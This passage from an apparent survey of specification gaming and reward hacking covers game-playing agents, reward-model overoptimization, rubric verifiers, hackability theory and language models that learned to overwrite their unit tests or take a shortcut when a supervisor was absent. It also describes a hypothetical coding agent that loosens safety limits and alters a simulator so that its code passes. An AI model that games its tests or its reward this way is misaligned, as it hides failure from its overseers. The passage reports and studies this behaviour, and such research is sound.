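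The fitted reward was higher for some hand positions than for others. Ordinary learning would lead the agent to the higher-scoring positions even if it had no notion of a judge or a camera, though later accounts often say that it learned to fool its judges.

More feedback would not necessarily have helped in the grasping task, because people's choices were themselves wrong. Further comparisons can correct a fitted reward that predicts those choices badly, but more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake, so the researchers had to change what the judges could see.

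### A game that never ends

The wolf that ran into a boulder scored better by ending its round early. Tom Murphy's program, described in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), instead kept a lost game from ending. It was a search program and did not train a policy, though people often list it with reinforcement-learning agents.

Murphy wanted to automate old Nintendo games without telling the computer their rules. The first part of his program uses a short recording of a person playing to find values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tend to go up. It can also combine values in order of importance. In Super Mario Bros., for example, level 4 of world 1 leads to level 1 of world 2. The level number falls, but the pair still counts as higher because the world number comes first. The second part tries many sequences of button presses on a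 simulated console and picks those that raise the values most.

This worked well on Super Mario Bros. and badly on Tetris, where the player packs falling pieces into complete rows. The program completed no rows. Murphy suspects that it stacked pieces as fast as possible because each one earned a few points when it landed. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program pressed pause and never resumed.

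He suggests why the program also paused in another game, Bubble Bobble. Some memory values keep rising during a pause, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, so a paused game probably looks like modest progress. The program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the pieces were piled to the top, so there was presumably no good continuation to find.

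The program could pause because it built its moves from pieces of the human recording, and a player has to press start, which is also the pause button, to get through the opening menus. Murphy disliked simply banning the button. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, but had not tried this when he wrote the paper. Banning the button would not have improved the program's Tetris, because it was already playing badly before it paused and would have lost if it had kept playing.

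### Flaws in a simulated world

In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Rewards are zero for the first 40% of each episode, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can prepare. There is no reward for using the boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

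| Strategy | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter | About 380 million |
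| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The fifth strategy, which the team called box surfing, works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allows this even when they aren't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore grab it and move both itself and the box. A seeker climbs a locked ramp, steps onto a box and rides it to the hiders' shelter.

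The agents could have exploited this flaw from the first episode, but they took about 380 million episodes to find it. If the researchers had stopped training at 300 million, they would have reported four strategies and had no reason to suspect the flaw.

Some hiders exploited a different loophole by running out of the arena, shielding themselves with boxes. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, says that this happened in rare cases when leaving carried no penalty. The published version closes the loophole by deducting 10 points from an agent that goes too far outside.

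The other well-known exploit comes from Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player changes the colours of cubes in a pyramid by hopping on them while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method instead of the learning rules described earlier. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each play one game, and formed the next network from a weighted average of the 50 best.

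Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* quotes the paper on two tricks their networks found. In the first, the player jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is beside it, and the enemy follows. The player loses a life but earns enough points for the enemy's death to gain another life and repeat the trick. In the second, the player completes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. The game does not move on to the next level, but the cubes start to blink and the score rises sharply, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

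The first trick requires no bug, only the game's scoring and the researchers' decision not to end an episode when the player loses a life. They wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. Go-Explore, faced with a similar trick, ended the episode when a life was lost.

The second trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games. The average score over all 30 was 263,242, so each success must have added somewhat less than a million points. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* that this "certainly doesn't look right". He did not know the Atari version's code and doubted that the arcade machine would behave the same way.

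Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, which designers can make anywhere. Someone building a system to manage real traffic, for example, may assume without thinking that the routing software has no security holes.

### A reward that favoured goblins

A designer may also not know everything a reward responds to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its language models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors far more often than the company wanted. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025, when ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before GPT-5.1's release.

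ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for the model. Its instructions asked for playful language, and in training OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage that style. Staff later compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in the other responses. During training, mentions also rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from the answers with those instructions. Some of the models' answers were then used as examples to train later models, which strengthened the habit.

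OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It launched without a Nerdy option, yet used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, that the model should never talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces the instruction.

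The score comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured these words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared.

It is also hard to fault any one answer. The Nerdy instructions asked for playfulness, and a single goblin joke can be charming. The joke became a problem when it recurred in answer after answer, and a reward that scores each answer separately cannot penalise that repetition.

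### When is a solution clever, and when is it gaming?

Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped brick with AlphaGo's move 37 from its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected, but the move helped win the game, as the designers wanted, while the flip did nothing towards building a stack. Still, Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

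The designer's intent settles the matter for the brick, since nobody who wanted a stack would accept a brick lying upside down on the table. Box surfing is harder to judge, because the designers had no opinion about it beforehand. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted chasing, hiding and fort-building. They expected locking away the ramps to be the last strategy to appear, and surfing surprised them.

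The main text of their paper counts surfing among the six strategies that show how competition leads to sophisticated tool use. But the closing discussion lists it with the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment, and calls for ways to build environments "without these unwanted behaviors".

Going back to a more general intention doesn't settle whether surfing is a clever solution or an exploit. Baker and colleagues wanted the seekers to keep the hiders in view, which surfing helps them do, but they also wanted skills grounded in realistic physics, and nobody can drag along a box while standing on it. Both aims are in the paper, and there was no reason to rank them until surfing brought them into conflict. The researchers' response offers little guidance either, because they listed both surfing and leaving the arena as exploits, but penalised leaving the arena and kept surfing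 in the published results.

In other cases, whether a solution is unintended depends on whose intent counts. Davis thought the blinking cubes looked wrong, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the Q*bert exploits among their paper's contributions. They wanted to compare ways of getting high scores, and their method had reached a very high one. Krakovna and colleagues write that if the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, it doesn't matter whether the agent used a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign.

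Murphy likewise presents his program's use of bugs as an appealing feature. In one example, the game credits Mario with stomping on an enemy above him, because it counts any contact while he is moving down as a stomp. A designer who wanted to test whether the level was too hard for people would have to discard that run.

Intent can settle whether a behaviour is gaming if someone had a specific enough purpose in advance. Otherwise, people have to choose the purpose afterwards, and those who choose differently will disagree about the answer. The argument over whether KataGo really lost to an opponent that exploited the scoring rule was partly a disagreement about purpose.

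### What a collection of cases can show

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and researchers' submissions. These examples prove that the problem occurs and show the forms it takes. They also show that no single learning method is responsible. The Lego agent learned value estimates, the hide-and-seek agents used a policy-gradient method, the Q*bert players came from an evolutionary method, and Murphy's program only searched.

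But the list cannot show how often gaming happens. People report cases that are surprising or funny, they cannot report those they never noticed, and nobody adds training runs in which the agent did the task. The original reports seldom help either. For example, Popov and colleagues trained ten agents in each condition but do not say how many flipped the brick.

In the Q*bert paper, one of three runs with the researchers' method averaged a score in the hundreds of thousands after five hours of training, while the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. None of the three runs with a rival evolutionary method averaged more than 12,775. Someone who saw only one of these six runs would probably have missed the bug.

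Measuring how often models game their tasks requires a fixed set of tasks, a definition of gaming and a count of every attempt, including those without gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent measurements of this kind for language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one programming test. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people's real coding sessions and found flagrant or highly consequential cheating in nearly 2% of them. The two figures are based on different tasks and definitions, so neither is a general rate.

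Such studies have so far given mixed results on whether more capable models game tasks more often. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. Tests with ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks for measuring this kind of cheating, showed the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, which uses longer programming tasks, found less gaming in more capable models.

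## Can one tell in advance whether an objective will be gamed?

Researchers usually call the specified objective the *proxy* and the intended objective the *true reward*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy as *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. A proxy is therefore *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher proxy return has the lower true return. A proxy can still be unhackable if a change of policy raises one return and leaves the other unchanged.

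### A robot with three rooms

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Each reward lists the points for the three rooms in that order:

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One room never earns more than two |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
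| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Two rooms are always worth more than one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen, but are worth less |

Leaving out a room or ignoring small differences is therefore sometimes safe, depending on the numbers.

The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. Its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

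Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless one set of weights is in effect a rescaled copy of the other, some small trade between actions will raise one sum and lower the other. In the example, the policy trades a lot of cleaning in the kitchen for a little more in the attic. Potential-based shaping passes the test only because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

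The theorem need not hold for a finite set of policies, because the set may not contain the policies that such a trade requires. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies, but the designer may have little choice of proxy. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. For each strict ranking of them that a reward can produce, the designer can ignore the difference between only one particular pair.

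The theorem still holds if the agent is restricted to policies close to the best one, or to policies that are nearly deterministic but sometimes explore, because both sets allow small changes in every direction. Policy-gradient learners make this kind of change.

### Possible and likely

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't show that a learner will make it. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, and a policy-gradient method trains it on the proxy that leaves out the kitchen. If cleaning one room doesn't affect the others, the robot learns to clean the attic and bedroom every day and, on average, still cleans the kitchen half the time, so the true return rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If the battery lasted for only two rooms, however, cleaning the kitchen would lower the proxy reward, and the robot would learn to skip it.

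The definition also does not account for how much true return the agent loses or how hard the policies are to find. Skalse and colleagues note that a proxy for washing dishes is technically hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to start from that policy. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Because nearly every practical proxy fails the test, it cannot separate dangerous proxies from harmless ones, and researchers have had to look for the difference by experiment.

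### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic attempt. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. The flaws were of three kinds:

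| Kind of flaw | Meaning | Rewards tested | Rewards that led to a fall in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right considerations in the wrong proportions | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the one that matters | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The right quantity, but measured in only part of the area or period | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys and used the average speed of all cars as the proxy. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 25 metres per second, and the average is 25. If it stops on the ramp, the others keep going at 30, and the average is 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp.

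In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly as the network grew, because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen no sign of the coming drop.

Checking whether the two rewards usually rise and fall together would not have been a reliable test either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the rewards over 30 runs of each policy and found it strongly positive in most cases, even for agents that gamed the proxy. The correlation was lower after training than before, but still high.

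Some of these results depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the true reward to be the cost to a patient with little money. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was a failure only because early restrictions are politically damaging. Greater capability also did no harm in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving with as few shots as possible. Larger networks mostly flew better and scored more points too.

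### The peak in the curve

Gaming follows a more regular pattern in language models. Designers often train these models to raise their score from a *reward model*, which is itself trained on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens as training pushes this score higher. Human judgments were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and smaller reward models trained on its choices served as proxies.

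The researchers optimised answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the policy by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is its square root, these formulas fit the true score:

Best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

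Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
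| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising all the way down the table, so it cannot tell the designer when to stop.

Simple random error in the proxy would not produce this decline. If the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, the true score would keep rising by a fixed share of each gain in the proxy. That share would be half if the true score and the noise had equal variances. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of another kind or have a different distribution.

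"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a formula that can forecast how the true score changes as optimization increases. The version for best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers, was chosen using samples of up to 1,000 answers and still fitted well when tested on samples of up to 60,000. But the forecast needs true scores from the early part of the curve, which a designer would normally have to get from human judges.

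Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not game the proxy more. The true scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and gap between proxy and true score. So more capable agents do not always game the proxy more, although the traffic experiments might have suggested that they do.

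The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's choices. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a designer can safely push with a given amount of data. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to:

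√ min(log M, K)

If a reward model is trained on M comparisons and the designer allows a KL divergence of K, further optimisation can add nothing once K exceeds log M, and it may do harm. More data raises this limit very slowly, since doubling the gain would take 100 million comparisons instead of 100. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It can help a designer limit optimisation, but it does not identify what the policy will exploit beyond that limit.

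### Training on a checklist

In rubric-based training, each question comes with a list of criteria, such as facts that the answer should mention. A language model, called the verifier, marks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three more capable models check the marking.

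With the weak verifier, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 of training. By step 450 the score had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger verifier, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, and measured the share that all three checkers rejected:

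| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | From 39% to 65% | From 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier had wrongly credited only 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. These figures are not directly comparable with the error rates for credit gained during training, because they cover every criterion and use a majority verdict from the checkers instead of a unanimous one. Still, a verifier's error rate on ordinary answers can greatly understate its error rate on the new credit a policy earns in training.

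Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer implied but didn't state, or accepted statements that were on topic but missed the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

The stronger verifier cut the loss in overall quality, compared with the weak verifier, by more than half on medical questions and by about four-fifths on science questions, but it could not correct the rubric itself. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 86% of the time, but the same judges without it preferred the original model's answer 78% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something,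 and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their checkers were also language models, which may miss the same problems as the verifiers. They did not test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

### Auditing the verifier first

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict, from the verifier alone, how much damage gaming would do. They chose a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A language model receives a request to a computer system, such as a tool call, along with the decision to allow or block it, and must name the features of the request that led to the decision. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, few enough for the program to work out which features matter in each. The true reward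 falls if the model leaves out a relevant feature or adds an irrelevant one.

For the audit, the researchers wrote sample explanations of known quality and had each verifier score them. *Selection error* is the chance that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. They also recorded whether the verifier scored too high or too low on average. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model, which started with a true score of 0.731, against each verifier:

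| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | Improvement |
| The true score, but with similar features lumped together | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| The true score, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | Weaker learning |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padding |
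| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | Almost no learning |

(Two scores are from runs with different random seeds.)

The model padded its explanations because extra features never make a sufficient explanation insufficient. If three features settle the decision, a list of eight that includes those three settles it too. The model learned to name almost every feature, and in the first of the two runs the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

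The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, giving no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps because the model nearly always stated the decision correctly. The same happens when every rollout in a GRPO group succeeds.

Selection error predicted the results of training better than the number of wrong verdicts did. Deleting one important rule from the verifier's copy of the system's policy changed 10% of the verifier's decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042. Models that trained with a rule missing did as well as those that trained on the true score. GRPO-style training compares answers within a group, so a verifier whose scores are too high or too low overall can still train a model correctly if it ranks the answers correctly.

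For a given selection error, verifiers that scored too high did more damage than those that scored too low. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that the model can optimize toward answers that are scored too high, while scoring answers too low mostly means that good ones are discarded.

The size of the damage was much harder to predict. In ten repeat runs with other software and models, training on the padding verifier always produced a lower true score than training on the true score, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.2. In seven runs, the gap was clearly larger than the statistical error. One model was barely harmed at first but lost 0.09 after the researchers gave it better preparatory training, so a model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the verifier.

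The researchers also fitted their formula for the amount of damage only after the first set of runs, so those runs do not test it. The audit needs examples whose true scores are known, which is the largest obstacle to wider use. A designer who could compute the true reward for every answer would usually train on it directly. A small set of answers scored by experts might be enough, but it would have to include the kind of answer that training later produces, such as the padded lists here.

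### Is catastrophe the default?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a capable enough agent will disastrously game almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes. Their argument does not apply to an objective that rewards imitating human actions, because the reward then depends on the actions themselves rather than on their outcomes.

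The danger of a wrong goal comes from pursuing it competently. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and almost any such world would be terrible for people. Catastrophe here means a result below a safety threshold that lies between these two outcomes.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

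information ≥ (1/p) × D

A capable agent trying to bring about a given outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face, and *p* is the highest such chance for any outcome. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the value of optimising a random reward. If the maximum true reward is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and optimising a random reward has a value of about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits.

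The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must list about a million safe ones to expect that the agent can reach one. In this example the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much. But Marklund and colleagues also consider a coding agent that runs a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test results. They suppose that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of them. The claim that no designer could supply enough information depends on these rough estimates as well as on the theorem.

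The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.
- Which outcomes are attainable has no connection with which are good.
- The true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other.

A critic would most likely reject the last assumption, because people's preferences have structure. Someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that a slightly different blackout is bad too, and reward models are useful only because they generalise in this way. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but the reward of one group still gives no information about the reward of another.

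Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a whole group may be no easier to reach than one of its members. The critic can reply that some groups are much broader. "The electricity grid keeps running roughly as it does today" covers an enormous number of possible futures, and a capable agent could probably bring about one in almost any environment. If such a group fits the theorem's conditions, *p* is close to 1 and the factor of millions or billions disappears. The designer would still have to write a proxy that matches this group, and an agent might find a future that satisfies the proxy but leaves the grid unsafe. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the coding agent reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code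 still passes the tests.

The first two assumptions can also be challenged. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises less strongly can do better than an uninformed one, even with very little information about the true reward. This agrees with the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Marklund and colleagues also expect a designer who keeps correcting the proxy during use to need less information at the start. They leave open when systems that stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximise a reward afterwards, as many current systems do, are safe.

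## Does failure at the intended task push a learner toward an unintended one?

The boat in the lagoon may have started circling without first failing at its race, while the wolf seems to have run into a boulder because it was bad at catching sheep. Neither case settles whether failure leads to gaming, since nobody reran them with an easier course or slower sheep. A proper test has to change how often the intended task earns reward while keeping the shortcut the same.

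### Two models that could edit their tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, ran such a test on two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion). They used GRPO to train the models on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website. Each response earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more only if it passed every test.

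The researchers also let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never told them to. A model could earn 3.5 points either by solving the problem or by replacing the tests with ones that any program would pass. Wu and Tang wanted a setting in which gaming is easy to recognise, and they don't claim that engineers normally grant such access.

Training went through the same three phases in all five runs of each model:

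| Training steps | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Rewrote the tests in a large share of responses | Most rewrites failed, because the new tests still checked the answers and the model's own code got them wrong |
| 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems | Few solutions were correct |
| 25 onwards | Went back to rewriting, with tests that only printed a message | The rewrites worked and took over |

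By the end of training, Phi rewrote the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. Both were also worse at programming than copies that trained without access to the tests. When neither version could access the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of new LeetCode problems and its copy solved 15.2%. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

In the first phase, both models rewrote tests from step one, before training had penalised any honest attempt, so this phase does not fit a simple account in which failure leads to gaming. Most of the failures in those ten steps came from gaming, and they moved the models towards honest work.

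### What brought the rewriting back

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to rewriting because solving problems honestly earned so little reward in the second phase. They first tested this by training on easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting. Llama solved fewer and went back to rewriting despite the easier problems.

Easier problems may differ in other ways, so the researchers then limited the reward for honest work directly. A training step normally used 256 responses. The researchers let at most 50 correct ones count towards each update, then 40, 30, 20 and 10. With lower limits, both models had a shorter honest phase and returned to rewriting earlier. Phi had stayed honest on these problems without a limit.

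This is good evidence that scarce reward for honest work can lead to gaming. It is weaker evidence about failure itself, because the limit took away reinforcement for successes without making the problems harder. The limit probably also slowed the models' progress as programmers, which would have caused more failures later, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of scarce reward from the effect of failure.

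Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing result looks like, which helped them find a rewrite that worked. But with their limit of 10, the models got much less reinforcement for honest solutions and the successful rewriting still came sooner, which counts against a strong version of this idea.

Wu and Tang observed the three phases in only two small models, with one kind of loophole. Two newer models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, ended up rewriting the tests on 79% and 75% of problems under the same conditions, but Wu and Tang do not describe how this behavior developed during training.

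### When early reward ends the search

Çağatan and Zhao seem to find the opposite in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). In their experiments, the trouble began when a model earned reward too early. They used the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of these puzzles, the agent receives a reward while a separate, hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted.

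The researchers turned the grids into text and used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both measures and showed no gap like the one that appeared later, so the gap must have come from the training.

In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger models reached a reward of about 22 this way, but their hidden score was near 0.

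Completing laps would have earned a reward of about 50, so stepping back and forth was a poor strategy even by the reward the models trained on. But no model completed a lap during training, and GRPO can only compare strategies that appear in its samples. The models resemble the bandit learners that settled on an arm that gave a reward of 0.7 when another gave 1. They are also a doubtful example of specification gaming, because they earned less than half the possible reward.

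Absent Supervisor is a clearer case. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent to always avoid the tile. The models took the short route when the supervisor was absent. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the reward rose to about 40 and the hidden score to about 25.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute both results to poor exploration. Their models could read the grid well enough to reach the nearest reward at once, and then stopped looking. The researchers tried several remedies:

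- They told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, it explored more at first, then settled on the same shortcut.
- They let the model see its last ten steps instead of two, so that it could notice repetition. This made no difference.
- They compared individual steps as well as whole attempts, in case GRPO's single score per attempt was too coarse. This made no difference either.
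- They added an entropy bonus. A small one left the shortcuts in place, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

Poor exploration is a convincing explanation for Boat Race, but less so for Absent Supervisor, where the short route earns more than the safe one when the agent is unsupervised. An agent that had explored everything would still take the short route, so it is not surprising that the exploration prompt failed there. Of these remedies, Çağatan and Zhao report trying only the entropy bonus on Boat Race, where exploration could have helped.

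A third puzzle, Island Navigation, is the most similar to the wolf's case. The agent should reach a goal without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for every step. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. Failure at the task made a bad alternative attractive, but this was an ordinary failure because the reward matched what the designer wanted. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal.

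### One rule for both results

Scarce reward brought on gaming in one study, and early reward locked it in in the other. The same learning rule accounts for both. Suppose a model has only two strategies. It games with probability *x*, for an average reward of R_g, and works honestly the rest of the time, for an average reward of R_h. In the softmax policy-gradient method described earlier, the average push towards gaming is proportional to:

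x (1 − x) (R_g − R_h)

If the model uses only one of the strategies, the push is zero because there is nothing to compare. It is also zero if both strategies earn the same reward, as when every response in a group fails. Failure affects the push only by lowering R_h, the average reward the model currently earns for honest work.

In Wu and Tang's experiment, honest code that compiles and succeeds with probability *p* earns 0.5 + 3*p* on average. A rewrite earns 0.5 if it compiles but fails and 3.5 if it works. The difference R_g − R_h is then:

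| Honest success rate | Rewrites that never work | Rewrites that always work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| 60% | −1.8 | +1.2 |

Easier problems therefore help in two ways. For the same *x*, the push away from rewriting is six times as strong while the model's rewrites still fail, so the model may stop trying them before it finds one that works. If it does find one, the pull towards rewriting is less than half as strong. This would explain why Phi stayed honest on the easier problems, and why limiting the reward for correct answers undid the effect.

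However, the last column stays positive at any honest success rate below 100%. A rewrite that always works will eventually beat honest work that sometimes fails, provided the model keeps sampling the rewrite. On this account, a higher success rate delays gaming and makes the model less likely to discover it, but gaming still yields more reward than honest work.

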